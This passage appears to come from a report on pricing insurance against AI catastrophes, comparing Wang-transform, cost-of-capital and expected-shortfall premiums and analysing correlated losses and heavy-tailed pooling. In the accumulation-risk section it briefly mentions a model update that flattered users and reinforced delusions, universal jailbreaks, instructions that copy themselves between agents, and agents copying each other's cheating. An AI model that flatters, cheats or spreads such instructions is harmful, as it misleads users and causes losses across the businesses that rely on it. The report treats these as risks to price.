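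Pelsser's counterexample is a share whose return tends to revert to a long-term average. Suppose its annual volatility is 20% and the speed of reversion is 0.5 a year. Over ten years, arbitrage-free pricing requires the logarithm of the share price to have a standard deviation of 63%, because traders who hedge an option continuously remain exposed to the full daily volatility. The Wang transform shifts the distribution without widening it, so it keeps the 20% standard deviation that mean reversion produces. It would therefore price many long-term options on this share far too low.

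The proof rules out the transform as a universal method, but it matters less for AI catastrophe cover. Nobody can reproduce the payment in Example A by trading shares and bonds, so the payment has no unique arbitrage-free price that the transform could fail to match. *Methodological Considerations in the Statistical Modeling of Catastrophe Bond Prices* likewise argues that principles based on complete markets, in which traders can reproduce any payment, don't apply to catastrophe bonds.

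Contracts that mix the two kinds of risk need both methods. *CAT Bond Pricing Under a Product Probability Measure with POT Risk Characterization* uses adjusted probabilities for the catastrophe and standard financial pricing for interest rates. An insurer could price a long-term AI policy the same way. But if the policy paid out when a developer's share price halved, Pelsser's objection would apply in full, because investors can trade the shares.

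In *A general class of distortion operators for pricing contingent claims*, Godin, Lai and Trottier (2019) developed a more flexible family of rules that includes the Wang transform and can be made consistent with either arbitrage-free or equilibrium pricing. They found evidence in catastrophe bond data that models with sudden jumps are appropriate and that aversion to natural disasters affects prices. These rules may describe the bond market better, but they have more parameters to estimate, which is a disadvantage for a risk with no prices.

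### Choosing λ without a traded price

For a traded risk, an underwriter can find λ by adjusting it until the formula reproduces the market price. Catastrophe bonds are the nearest traded comparison for AI catastrophes, but estimates of λ from them vary widely. Ery and Koch obtained 0.737 for a German windstorm bond, using a 7% spread that they chose to match similar bonds. They cite earlier estimates of 1.23 for California earthquakes and 0.7 for bonds issued between 1999 and mid-2009.

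Wang also prices an option that pays out if December in Chicago is unusually cold. Temperature is not traded, so Wang assumes that the seller wants a Sharpe ratio of 0.25 and uses that figure as λ. With this λ, an option with an expected payment of $29.68 costs $42.70.

| Basis for λ | λ | Example A at 1% | Example A at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's weather option | 0.25 | $19 million | $0.26 million |
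| Illustrative value used above | 0.45 | $30 million | $0.54 million |
| Catastrophe bonds, 1999 to 2009 | 0.70 | $52 million | $1.3 million |
| German windstorm | 0.737 | $56 million | $1.4 million |
| California earthquake | 1.23 | $136 million | $6.4 million |

These values aren't strictly comparable, because each depends on a loss model. When Ery and Koch used a different wind model for the same bond, λ changed only from 0.737 to 0.749, but the choice of model can matter much more. *An Application of Geometric Riemannian Pricing Algorithm for Valuing Catastrophe Bonds* (Safarveisi, 2026) studied a hypothetical earthquake bond using 18 quarterly spreads from a real one. Together, the spreads implied that investors priced the bond as if a payout were 9.2 times as likely as the model predicted.

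Safarveisi proves that such prices provide almost no information about how to divide the 9.2 between more frequent earthquakes and more severe ones. The preferred solution made earthquakes 3.5 times as frequent and applied a Wang transform to their severity with a parameter of 1.037. An alternative fitted the prices slightly better, but it made earthquakes 26 times as frequent as in the model, and less severe. A single transform applied to the bond's annual payout probability of 0.49% would need a λ of about 0.89. An underwriter who applied this study's 1.037 to an annual probability would be misapplying it, because it is a parameter for severity.

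Prices for AI policies would be more relevant than earthquake bonds, but they have a similar problem. For an all-or-nothing policy with premium P (before expenses), limit m and claim probability p:

λ = Φ⁻¹(P ÷ m) − Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose an insurer charges $500,000 for a $25 million policy of this kind (invented figures). λ is 0.27 if the annual probability of a claim is 1%, and 1.04 if it is 0.1%. The insurer could be charging this price because it expects more claims or because it wants more compensation for risk. Years of claims data could eventually show which reason applies for deployers' routine errors, but not for catastrophes.

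Wang also suggests setting λ from the capital that the insurance industry holds. An underwriter would choose the value at which the total risk loading on all policies gives investors their required return. This requires no traded price, and insurers know roughly what return their investors want. A λ chosen this way already includes the cost of capital. But it reflects an average policy, so the underwriter still has to judge how strongly AI losses would coincide with other losses. Nobody has data from past AI catastrophes to estimate that correlation.

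In the one-factor transform, the choice of λ matters less than the estimated probability. Going from the table's lowest λ to its highest multiplies the premium for the 1% version of Example A by about seven. With λ fixed at 0.45, raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the premium by 56, and informed people could disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least that much.

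## Loading for capital with expected shortfall

An underwriter with no market price from which to estimate λ can use the cost-of-capital method, which sets the loading equal to a cost the insurer bears, the return that investors want on its capital.

### The cost-of-capital premium

The idea is at least as old as Adam Smith, who wrote that premiums must cover losses and expenses and leave the profit that an equal capital could earn in "any common trade" (quoted in Mildenhall and Major, *Pricing Insurance Risk*, 2022). According to *Time-Consistent Actuarial Valuations* (2011), the Swiss insurance supervisor introduced the modern version as part of its method for calculating how much capital insurers need.

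The method needs a measure of a bad year, here the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years. The premium already covers the expected loss, so investors supply the difference, and they charge an annual return r on it:

Premium = E[X] + r × (ES(X) − E[X])

In the 0.1% version of Example A, the worst 1% of 1,000 typical years consists of one year with a $1 billion loss and nine with none, so the expected shortfall is $100 million. Subtracting the expected loss of $1 million leaves $99 million of capital. At an illustrative 8% a year, that capital costs $7.9 million, and adding back the expected loss gives an annual premium of $8.9 million.

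| Annual probability | Expected loss | Expected shortfall, 99% level | Capital | Premium | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $1 billion | $990 million | $89.2 million | 8.9 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $100 million | $99 million | $8.9 million | 8.9 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 million | $9.9 million | $0.89 million | 8.9 |

The multiple is the same in every row because expected shortfall averages a rare loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. For any loss probability up to 1%, the expected shortfall is exactly 100 times the expected loss, so the multiple is 1 + 0.08 × 99 = 8.92 and doesn't rise as the loss becomes rarer.

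The multiple depends heavily on the chosen level. For the 0.1% version, it rises to 16.9 if the insurer averages the worst 0.5% of years and to 80.9 if the insurer averages the worst 0.1%.

The insurer can also use the premium to pay claims, so investors need to supply slightly less capital. If they supply only the expected shortfall minus the premium, as in the Casualty Actuarial Society's formula, the premium for the 0.1% version falls from $8.9 million to $8.3 million.

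### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Value-at-risk is the loss that an insurer has a specified small chance of exceeding. Article 101 of Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, requires enough capital to cover this loss at a 99.5% confidence level over one year, as set out in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. The Swiss Solvency Test instead uses expected shortfall at the 99% level. The test has been binding on all Swiss insurers since 2011, according to the IMF's *Technical Note on Insurance Regulation and Supervision* (2025), and the EU has recognized it as equivalent to Solvency II since 2016.

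The two standards are almost identical for normally distributed losses. Value-at-risk at 99.5% is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, and expected shortfall at 99% is 2.67. *Cost-of-capital valuation with risky assets* (2025) shows that switching measures in this case only replaces one constant with another.

Value-at-risk and expected shortfall can give very different answers for a rare all-or-nothing loss. If the annual probability of loss in Example A is 0.5% or less, the value-at-risk at 99.5% is zero, because the insurer has at least a 99.5% chance of paying nothing. The 0.1% version, judged on its own, then needs no capital, so its premium is $1 million with no loading.

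The capital requirement can also jump. Suppose an insurer sells several independent $1 billion policies, each with a 0.1% chance of a claim. With five policies, the chance of at least one claim is 0.499%, so the value-at-risk is still zero. A sixth policy raises the chance to 0.6% and the value-at-risk to $1 billion. Expected shortfall at 99% rises by $100 million with each policy. Six insurers holding one policy each would need no capital under value-at-risk, while one insurer holding all six would need $1 billion, so value-at-risk fails the test that buyers shouldn't gain from splitting a risk.

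Solvency II applies value-at-risk to a whole company rather than to one policy, but the measure can miss a rare catastrophe at that scale too. In *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013) modeled a portfolio of 10,000 policies, each with an expected loss of 10 in a normal year and 30 in a crisis that affects every policy. They charged 15% on capital and calculated both value-at-risk and expected shortfall at the 99% level.

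| Annual chance of a crisis | Loading per policy, value-at-risk | Loading per policy, expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 0.1% | 0.029 | 0.323 |
| 1% | 2.837 | 2.970 |

Adding a 0.1% chance of a crisis multiplied the loading by about nine under expected shortfall but slightly reduced it under value-at-risk. Crisis years make up a tenth of the worst 1% of years, and each costs an extra 20 per policy. Expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst years, therefore rises by about 2, and the loading rises by 15% of that, or about 0.3.

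An underwriter who calculates expected shortfall for an all-or-nothing policy also has to be careful with the formula. A common shortcut is to average all losses at or above the value-at-risk. In the 0.1% version of Example A, the value-at-risk at 99% is zero, so every year qualifies and the answer is $1 million. Averaging only the losses strictly above zero gives $1 billion. The correct figure is $100 million. An earlier version of the Swiss rules, FINMA's *Circular 2017/3 SST* (2016), allows the shortcut only for continuous distributions and otherwise requires an average of the value-at-risk across all levels in the tail:

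ES = (1 ÷ 0.01) × ∫ VaR(u) du, from u = 0.99 to 1

### The return on capital

The right value of r is also debatable. Insurance supervisors set a rate for valuing an insurer's existing obligations. The Swiss rate is 6%. The Solvency II rate will fall from 6% to 4.75% under revised rules, according to Captive International. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) says those rules will apply from January 30, 2027. Busse and colleagues chose 15% before tax to give shareholders about 10% after tax.

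| Return on capital | Premium for the 0.1% version of Example A |
|---|---|
| 4.75% | $5.7 million |
| 6% | $6.9 million |
| 8% | $8.9 million |
| 15% | $15.9 million |

Investors who back a new policy on frontier AI could reasonably demand more than the supervisory rates, which apply to an insurer's whole book of business.

Investors also want to be paid for as long as their money is at risk. FINMA's circular adds up the cost of capital for every year until the insurer has met its obligations. If claims against a developer could keep $99 million of capital tied up for four years, the premium for the 0.1% version would be $32.7 million before any discount for interest.

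Insurers also usually hold more capital than the minimum. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), reported capital at 250% of the Swiss requirement in its *Financial Condition Report 2025*. An insurer that held 2.5 times the $99 million and charged the buyer for all of it would need a premium of $20.8 million.

### Setting aside the whole limit

With $100 million of assets, a company that sold only the 0.1% version of Example A could pay a tenth of a claim. The expected-shortfall premium assumes that the rest would come from capital supporting the insurer's other policies. A buyer that doesn't want to rely on that capital can ask for full collateral, which means that the insurer or its investors set aside the entire limit in advance. The premium is then:

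Premium = E[X] + r × (limit − E[X])

| Annual probability | Premium, expected shortfall | Premium, full collateral | Multiple, full collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $89.2 million | $89.2 million | 8.9 |
| 0.1% | $8.9 million | $80.9 million | 81 |
| 0.01% | $0.89 million | $80.1 million | 801 |

Full collateral makes the price almost independent of the probability. This helps when nobody can agree on the probability, but it makes cover for very rare events extremely expensive.

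An 8% return is probably too high for some of this capital. Investors who believed they had only a 0.01% chance of losing their money would compete by accepting lower returns. At 2%, the fully collateralized premium for the 0.1% version would be $21 million. Mildenhall and Major treat the amount of capital and its price as separate problems that need separate tools. Applying one rate to every dollar ignores how likely investors are to lose it. However, investors who doubt the estimated probability may insist on a high return even for capital that an insurer would supposedly almost never need.

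### Expected shortfall with heavy tails

For a Pareto loss, expected shortfall is a fixed multiple of value-at-risk. When the remaining tail probability shrinks to a fraction t of its original size, value-at-risk grows by a factor of t^(−1/α). Averaging over the tail gives:

ES ÷ VaR = ∫ t^(−1/α) dt, from 0 to 1 = α ÷ (α − 1)

The integral is finite only if the tail index α is above 1. The table applies the formula to Example B with no limit.

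| Tail index | ES ÷ VaR | Value-at-risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, 99% | Premium at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | $159 million | $476 million | $44 million |
| 1.2 | 6 | $178 million | $1.07 billion | $97 million |
| 1.1 | 11 | $188 million | $2.07 billion | $185 million |
| 1.0 | Infinite | $200 million | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.8 | Infinite | $238 million | Infinite | Infinite |

Value-at-risk rises by only half as the tail index falls from 1.5 to 0.8, so an insurer using it would hardly notice that its expected loss had become infinite. Expected shortfall also becomes infinite, which reveals the problem but leaves the insurer without a usable price. The same problem arises outside AI. Chen and Wang note that a standard Swiss Solvency Test document has a default tail index of 1 for some aircraft insurance, and at that value expected shortfall is finite only if something caps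 the loss.

Pooling can also increase the capital that insurers need. Chen and Wang report that for independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less, holding a tenth of each of ten risks gives a higher value-at-risk at every confidence level than holding all of one.

A policy limit makes the expected-shortfall premium finite again.

| Example B | $1 billion limit | $10 billion limit | $100 billion limit |
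|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall, index 1.5 | $32 million | $40 million | $42 million |
| Expected shortfall, index 0.8 | $58 million | $141 million | $272 million |
| Full collateral, index 1.5 | $84 million | $805 million | $8.0 billion |

With an index of 1.5, raising the limit from $1 billion to $100 billion increases the expected-shortfall premium by less than a third, while full collateral becomes almost 100 times as expensive. Nobody would pay $8 billion a year for a policy with an expected loss of $6 million, so full collateral is practical only for modest limits.

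### Sharing capital among policies

An insurer's policies rarely all have their worst year at once, so the insurer needs less capital than the sum of what each policy would need alone. Swiss Re's four main categories of risk (property and casualty, life and health, financial markets, and credit) would require $35.4 billion separately but require $19.8 billion together, measured by expected shortfall at the 99% level.

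The insurer then has to decide how much of the total each policy should pay for. The usual method, the Euler principle, is the subject of *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007). With expected shortfall, each policy's share is its own average loss in the portfolio's worst years:

Capital for a policy = average payment in the portfolio's worst 1% of years − expected loss

These shares add up to the capital for the whole portfolio. An insurer can estimate them by simulating many years, selecting the worst 1% for the company, and averaging what each policy paid in those years.

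The method is less reliable with value-at-risk. A policy's share then depends on its average loss in years when the portfolio's loss equals the value-at-risk, and a simulation contains few such years. *Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) adds that the shares aren't monotone under value-at-risk, so a policy with larger losses can receive less capital than one with smaller losses. It also recommends using the same risk measure for the whole portfolio and for the shares.

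The same AI policy can therefore cost one insurer much more to cover than another. Suppose a large reinsurer has normally distributed losses and the same total risk as Swiss Re, which implies a standard deviation of $7.4 billion. A small insurer's other losses are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $300 million. Each insurer adds the 0.1% version of Example A.

| Insurer | Chance of an AI claim in its worst 1% of years | Average payment in those years | Premium |
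|---|---|---|---|
| Large reinsurer, AI claims unrelated to other losses | 0.14% | $1.4 million | $1.03 million |
| Small insurer, AI claims unrelated to other losses | 8.4% | $84 million | $7.6 million |
| Large reinsurer, half of AI catastrophes fall in its worst years | 5% | $50 million | $4.9 million |
| Large reinsurer, all AI catastrophes fall in its worst years | 10% | $100 million | $8.9 million |

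The first two rows differ because the insurers differ in size. A $1 billion claim is a minor event for the large reinsurer, whose worst years have other causes, but it is usually enough to give the small insurer one of its worst years. The last two rows show that a large company loses its advantage if AI catastrophes also trigger its other policies or damage its investments. The premium can't exceed $8.9 million under this method, because a policy's share of the capital is never more than the policy would need on its own.

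A low price from a large reinsurer can thus be sound, but it becomes less sound as the reinsurer sells more AI cover, because AI catastrophes then cause more of its worst years. The reinsurer has to recalculate each policy's share of the capital as its portfolio changes, because a price that was right for the first AI policy may be much too low for the fiftieth.

### Example A under every rule

The table lists the simple loadings, the Wang transform and the capital-based prices for Example A, using the same parameters as before. The last column shows how much capital each loading for the 0.1% version could pay for at 8% a year.

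| Rule | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year | Capital the loading supports at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $40.0 million | $4.0 million | $0.40 million | $38 million |
| Variance | $39.7 million | $4.0 million | $0.40 million | $37 million |
| Standard deviation | $39.8 million | $10.5 million | $3.1 million | $119 million |
| Exponential | $39.8 million | $4.2 million | $0.42 million | $39 million |
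| Esscher | $40.1 million | $4.1 million | $0.41 million | $39 million |
| Proportional hazard | $46.4 million | $10.0 million | $2.2 million | $113 million |
| Wang, λ only | $30.3 million | $4.1 million | $0.54 million | $39 million |
| Wang, λ and Student-t | $59.7 million | $23.0 million | $11.1 million | $275 million |
| Capital by value-at-risk, 99.5% | $89.2 million | $1.0 million | $0.10 million | None |
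| Capital by expected shortfall, 99% | $89.2 million | $8.9 million | $0.89 million | $99 million |
| Full collateral | $89.2 million | $80.9 million | $80.1 million | $999 million |

Excluding value-at-risk, which adds no loading for the two rarer versions, the highest price is three times the lowest at a probability of 1%, about 20 times at 0.1% and 200 times at 0.01%. Every rule starts from the same expected loss, so the spread comes entirely from the loading, which falls at different rates as the catastrophe becomes rarer. Under the expected-value rule and expected shortfall, the loading falls to a tenth when the loss is ten times less likely. Under full collateral, it barely changes, because the insurer has to set aside $1 billion however unlikely the claim is.

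The last column shows how much the lower prices rely on capital that the insurer's other customers pay for. A $4 million premium and the capital it supports come to about $42 million, or 4% of a claim. The other $958 million has to come from the capital that other customers pay for. That is reasonable if those customers are homeowners and airlines, but much less so if they are businesses that use the same developer's model.

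## Adding the load for losses that strike many policies at once

A large insurer can sell catastrophe cover cheaply only if the other customers who pay for its capital don't all claim in the same year. An insurer that ignores accumulation risk, the chance that one cause will produce many claims, will charge too little for every policy exposed to that risk.

### How one cause reaches many policies

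The simplest shared cause is the failure of a supplier. Besides the three model providers behind more than 80% of deployments, Trout and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. A change to a model can also affect many businesses at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A business that relied on the updated model would have received the new behavior without changing anything itself.

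Different suppliers' products can also share a weakness. Researchers have demonstrated "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards of many models, and malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. A court ruling can also cause many losses at once by making thousands of deployers liable for something that was previously legally safe. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

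Agents can also cause widespread losses by interacting, even if none of them is defective. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to each other's sales, and purchasing or payment agents could do something similar. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied their neighbors' cheating, which suggests how bad behavior might spread through a network of agents.

None of these has yet produced a major insured loss. Trout and colleagues give several reasons the risk may be lower than the concentration figures suggest: each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup provider, and developers patch flaws quickly. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it helps less when the model keeps running and makes mistakes that nobody notices.

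### Why a model failure differs from a hurricane

Insurers already cover hurricanes and power cuts, which also produce thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues argue that the failure of a shared AI model is harder to insure because a faulty model update, unlike a hurricane or power cut, has no trigger outside the insured businesses and no obvious measure of severity, such as wind speed.

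The lack of a scale seems the more important of the two. Catastrophe models convert wind speed into damage, so an insurer can estimate losses from a storm stronger than any on record. Nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI model that starts giving subtly wrong answers. The argument about triggers is weaker because some of the failures Leung and colleagues have in mind, such as a regulator withdrawing a model from the market, do come from outside.

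Hurricane losses are also limited to one region, so a reinsurer can balance storms in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, but customers in both places may use the same AI model. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covered the combined losses when one model failure harms many insurers' customers.

### One hundred deployers

Suppose an insurer sells 100 deployers a policy of $10 million each. Every deployer has a 1% annual chance of a total loss, so the expected loss is $100,000 per policy and $10 million for the portfolio. (These figures are invented, like those in Examples A and B.)

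If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay zero, one or two claims a year. The chance of more than five is about 0.05%, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $50 million.

Now suppose that half of each deployer's risk comes from a defect in a model they all use. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the defect appears and all 100 deployers claim, and each deployer also has a chance of about 0.5% of causing a loss by itself. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $1 billion. With an 8% return on capital, the two premiums are:

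Independent: $10 million + 8% × ($50 million − $10 million) = $13.2 million

Half shared: $10 million + 8% × ($1 billion − $10 million) = $89.2 million

The multiple rises from about 1.3 to 8.9, so each deployer would pay $892,000 a year instead of $132,000 for the same cover against the same chance of loss.

The size of the increase depends on how the insurer defines a bad year.

| Measure of a bad year | Loss, independent | Loss, half shared | Multiple, independent | Multiple, half shared |
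|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, 99% | $40 million | $30 million | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $44 million | $517 million | 1.27 | 5.06 |
| Value-at-risk, 99.9% | $50 million | $1 billion | 1.32 | 8.92 |

Value-at-risk at 99% again misses the rare event. It even gives the more dangerous portfolio a lower premium, because the deployers have fewer claims in all other years. Value-at-risk at 99.9% is $1 billion whether the defect accounts for a fifth of the risk or all of it. Expected shortfall rises steadily as the defect accounts for more of the risk, which makes it the most useful of the three for setting this loading.

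Most of the extra premium pays for the shared defect. If the insurer excluded it, the expected loss would be $5 million and the premium, based on the 1-in-1,000-year loss, would be $7.8 million. Including the defect adds $5 million of expected loss and $81.4 million of premium, about 16 times that expected loss. A deployer might reasonably refuse to pay that, which is why Leung and colleagues doubt that customers would buy this cover at its full price.

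Selling more, smaller policies lowers the multiple for independent failures but not for a shared defect. If the insurer instead sold 10,000 policies of $100,000 each, the 1-in-1,000-year loss from independent failures would fall to about $13 million, and the multiple would fall to 1.03. The shared defect would still cost $1 billion, and its multiple would still be 8.9. Low limits don't solve the shared-defect problem either, because 100 policies of $10 million each add up to the same payment as in Example A.

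The earlier deployer example used an accumulation factor of 1.25 in the formula from Trout and colleagues. In this portfolio, the shared defect quadruples the premium calculated with expected shortfall. A factor of 1.25 would suit a portfolio in which only about 4% of each policy's risk was shared. An underwriter who picks a modest factor because it looks prudent is therefore assuming that customers' losses are largely independent.

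### Spreading policies across providers

An insurer could try to reduce the load by choosing customers that use different models. Suppose the 100 deployers are divided almost equally among three providers, and each provider's model has an independent 0.5% chance of a defect. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is then about $350 million, and the multiple falls from 8.9 to 3.7.

This saving disappears if the providers tend to fail together. If a weakness shared by all three models had more than a 0.1% chance per year of making them all fail, the 1-in-1,000-year loss would return to $1 billion.

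Some evidence suggests that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Possible explanations include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs.

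An underwriter shouldn't use 0.8 as the correlation between claims, though, because the study measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and all three models shared the same outcome. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three will have a large error in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models "agree too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare.

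An insurer could record the model provider, cloud company and main software tools that each of its policyholders uses, then calculate what it would owe if any one of those suppliers failed. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks these dependencies across the market.

### Pooling under the Wang transform

The capital calculation covers the whole portfolio. An underwriter who prices policies with the Wang transform also has to consider the whole portfolio, because a single policy's loss distribution contains no information about the other policies.

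The Wang transform is one of several distortion rules, which all price a loss as the area under an adjusted survival function, g(S(x)). Suppose n policies always suffer the same loss X. Their total exceeds x exactly when X exceeds x/n, so the premium is:

H(nX) = ∫ g(S(x/n)) dx = n × ∫ g(S(u)) du = n × H(X)

The price of the pool is therefore n times the price of one policy. Prices under the proportional-hazard rule and expected shortfall scale the same way.

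| 100 policies of $10 million, λ = 0.45 | Premium | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $14.5 million | 1.4 |
| Half of the risk shared | $24.6 million | 2.5 |
| All of the risk shared | $30.3 million | 3.0 |
| Each policy priced separately | $30.3 million | 3.0 |

Pooling independent losses cuts the premium by more than half, and the discount shrinks as more of the risk comes from one cause. An underwriter who prices each policy separately gives no discount, so a competitor who recognizes that some losses are independent could charge less.

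But a distortion rule of this kind can only remove the discount. The premium for a pool never exceeds the total for its parts, however much the insurer fears concentration. With λ at 0.45, the premium for the half-shared portfolio is $24.6 million, compared with about $51 million under the capital method using expected shortfall. An underwriter who wants the Wang transform to reflect the cost of holding that capital has to raise λ as the portfolio becomes more concentrated.

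### When independent losses don't pool

So far, independence has been the good case. But spreading independent losses with a tail index of 1 or less and no limit is harmful, which is why it raised value-at-risk in the earlier discussion of capital. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved this for independent Pareto losses X₁ to Xₙ with the same distribution. If an insurer takes shares θ₁ to θₙ that add up to 1, and at least two of them are positive, then for every amount x above the smallest possible loss:

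Pr(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > Pr(X₁ > x)

Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore choose the single risk, whatever their attitude to risk. Earlier results showed this only for extremely large losses or for particular distributions.

An insurer that shares losses pays a smaller part of each one but has a part in more of them. The proof shows that the second effect outweighs the first when the tail is heavy enough. For example, if two independent losses have a tail index of 1 and are each at least $100 million, the chance that a given loss exceeds x is $100 million ÷ x. An insurer that holds one of them whole then has a 20% chance of paying at least $500 million.

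Another insurer holds half of each. Its half of either loss is at least $50 million, so it will pay at least $500 million whenever the other loss is $900 million or more. Each loss has a 1 in 9 chance of being that large, and the chance that at least one is that large is:

1/9 + (8/9 × 1/9) = 17/81 ≈ 21%

This already exceeds 20%, and including cases in which two medium-sized losses, such as $600 million each, add up to enough raises it to 24.4%. Chen and colleagues apply the same argument to any amount and any pair of shares, then add further losses one at a time. The result also holds for tail indices below 1, because those losses are a convex function of losses with an index of 1.

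The result can't hold for losses with a finite average. A portfolio with a higher chance of exceeding every amount would also have a higher expected loss, but shares that add up to 1 leave the expected loss unchanged. So a portfolio with a higher chance of exceeding some amounts must have a lower chance of exceeding others.

The theorem also covers rare catastrophes, such as Example B. The table compares holding all of one Example B risk with holding a tenth of each of ten independent ones, without limits.

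| Annual chance of paying more than $1 billion | One whole risk | A tenth of ten risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index 1.5 | 0.063% | 0.02% |
| Tail index 0.8 | 0.32% | 0.5% |

Several later results strengthen this conclusion. According to Chen and Wang, each step toward equal shares makes a portfolio of these losses worse, so holding a tenth of each of ten risks is more dangerous than holding a fifth of each of five.

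Real policies are rarely identical. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) proves a "one-basket theorem" for independent risks that differ from each other. The theorem compares a diversified portfolio with putting everything into one risk, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the portfolio's shares. It gives conditions under which the diversified portfolio is more likely to exceed any given amount. The paper also shows that diversification makes small payments more likely, whatever the distribution. Infinite-mean losses are unusual because this effect can extend to payments of every size.

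*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (Liu and Mao, 2026) extends the analysis to losses that accumulate over time, and finds that diversification can increase an insurer's chance of ruin within a given period. Liu and Mao also warn that underwriters who look only at the tail index can misjudge the effect of pooling, because two distributions with the same tail can respond to it differently. In one of their examples, diversification is harmful over long periods but not uniformly harmful over short ones.

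*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that, for infinite-mean Pareto losses, an insurer is safer with several policies that always suffer the same loss than with the same number of independent policies, which reverses the usual view of shared causes. Actual policies have limits, so this result does not justify insuring 100 customers of one model.

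### How limits restore some of the benefit

A limit makes the expected loss finite, so the universal version of the theorem no longer applies and pooling again helps with the largest payments. Suppose each Example B policy has a $10 billion limit and a tail index of 0.8. If an insurer holds a tenth of each of ten independent policies instead of one whole policy, its expected shortfall at the 99% level falls from $1.6 billion to about $0.8 billion, and the premium under the capital method falls from $141 million to about $82 million.

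Chen and colleagues prove that pooling still raises the chance that payments exceed any given amount up to the smallest share multiplied by its limit. In this example that is a tenth of $10 billion, or $1 billion. If the insurer diversifies, it has a higher chance of paying more than $500 million and a much lower chance of paying more than $5 billion. Whether diversification helps therefore depends on how large a payment would put the insurer out of business.

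### Why no insurer may want to go first

Insurers could fail to form a pool even when pooling would make them much safer. Suppose several insurers each have $1 billion to pay claims, and each has sold one of these policies with a $10 billion limit. The losses are independent, and the insurers agree to divide all claims equally.

| Insurers in the pool | Annual chance that an insurer's share exceeds $1 billion |
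|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 0.36% |
| 5 | 0.44% |
| 15 | Less than 0.01% |

In a pool of five, an insurer's share of one loss can reach $2 billion, so a single catastrophe can still ruin it, and it now has a share in five possible catastrophes. In a pool of fifteen, its share is at most $667 million, so ruin requires at least two very large losses in the same year.

All fifteen insurers would benefit if they joined at the same time, but the first few would be worse off than if they had stayed out. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden called this a nondiversification trap in 2009. In their model, insurers may decline to offer catastrophe cover or to share risks through reinsurance, even though the market as a whole has enough capital. Heavy tails contribute to the trap. Limited liability does too, because shareholders can lose only what they invested and so gain less from avoiding the worst outcomes.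 A central body could help in the model by getting enough insurers to enter together.

With no limits, a larger pool wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues model a market in which insurers can trade losses with an infinite mean, and find that insurers may swap whole risks but never divide them. All parties can still benefit if the insurers pass losses to outsiders who hold no such risks and are more willing to bear them. When the losses have a finite mean, the insurers choose to share them.

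The trap is harder to escape with frontier AI because a pool can't include fifteen independent developer risks if there are only five or six developers. Even those developers' risks may not be independent. If one cause always produced the same loss on all fifteen policies in the table, each insurer's chance of ruin would be 0.32% no matter how many insurers joined the pool.

### The insurer's own investments

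An insurer that sells no AI policies can still lose money in an AI disaster, because it invests the money it holds to pay claims. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies account for roughly three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A catastrophe that led governments to restrict AI, or customers to abandon it, could reduce those companies' value just as claims arrived.

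Suppose the insurer of the 100 half-shared deployers keeps $1 billion to cover its 1-in-1,000-year loss and invests 20% of it in shares. If the disaster cuts share prices by 40%, the insurer loses $80 million and can no longer pay all its claims. To have $1 billion left after the fall, it must start with about $1.09 billion. At 8% on capital, this raises the premium from $89.2 million to about $96 million, and the multiple from 8.9 to 9.6.

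The insurer could avoid this cost by holding short-term government bonds, but it has less control over the price of new capital after a market crash. An underwriter using the Wang transform can account for this link to the market by raising λ.

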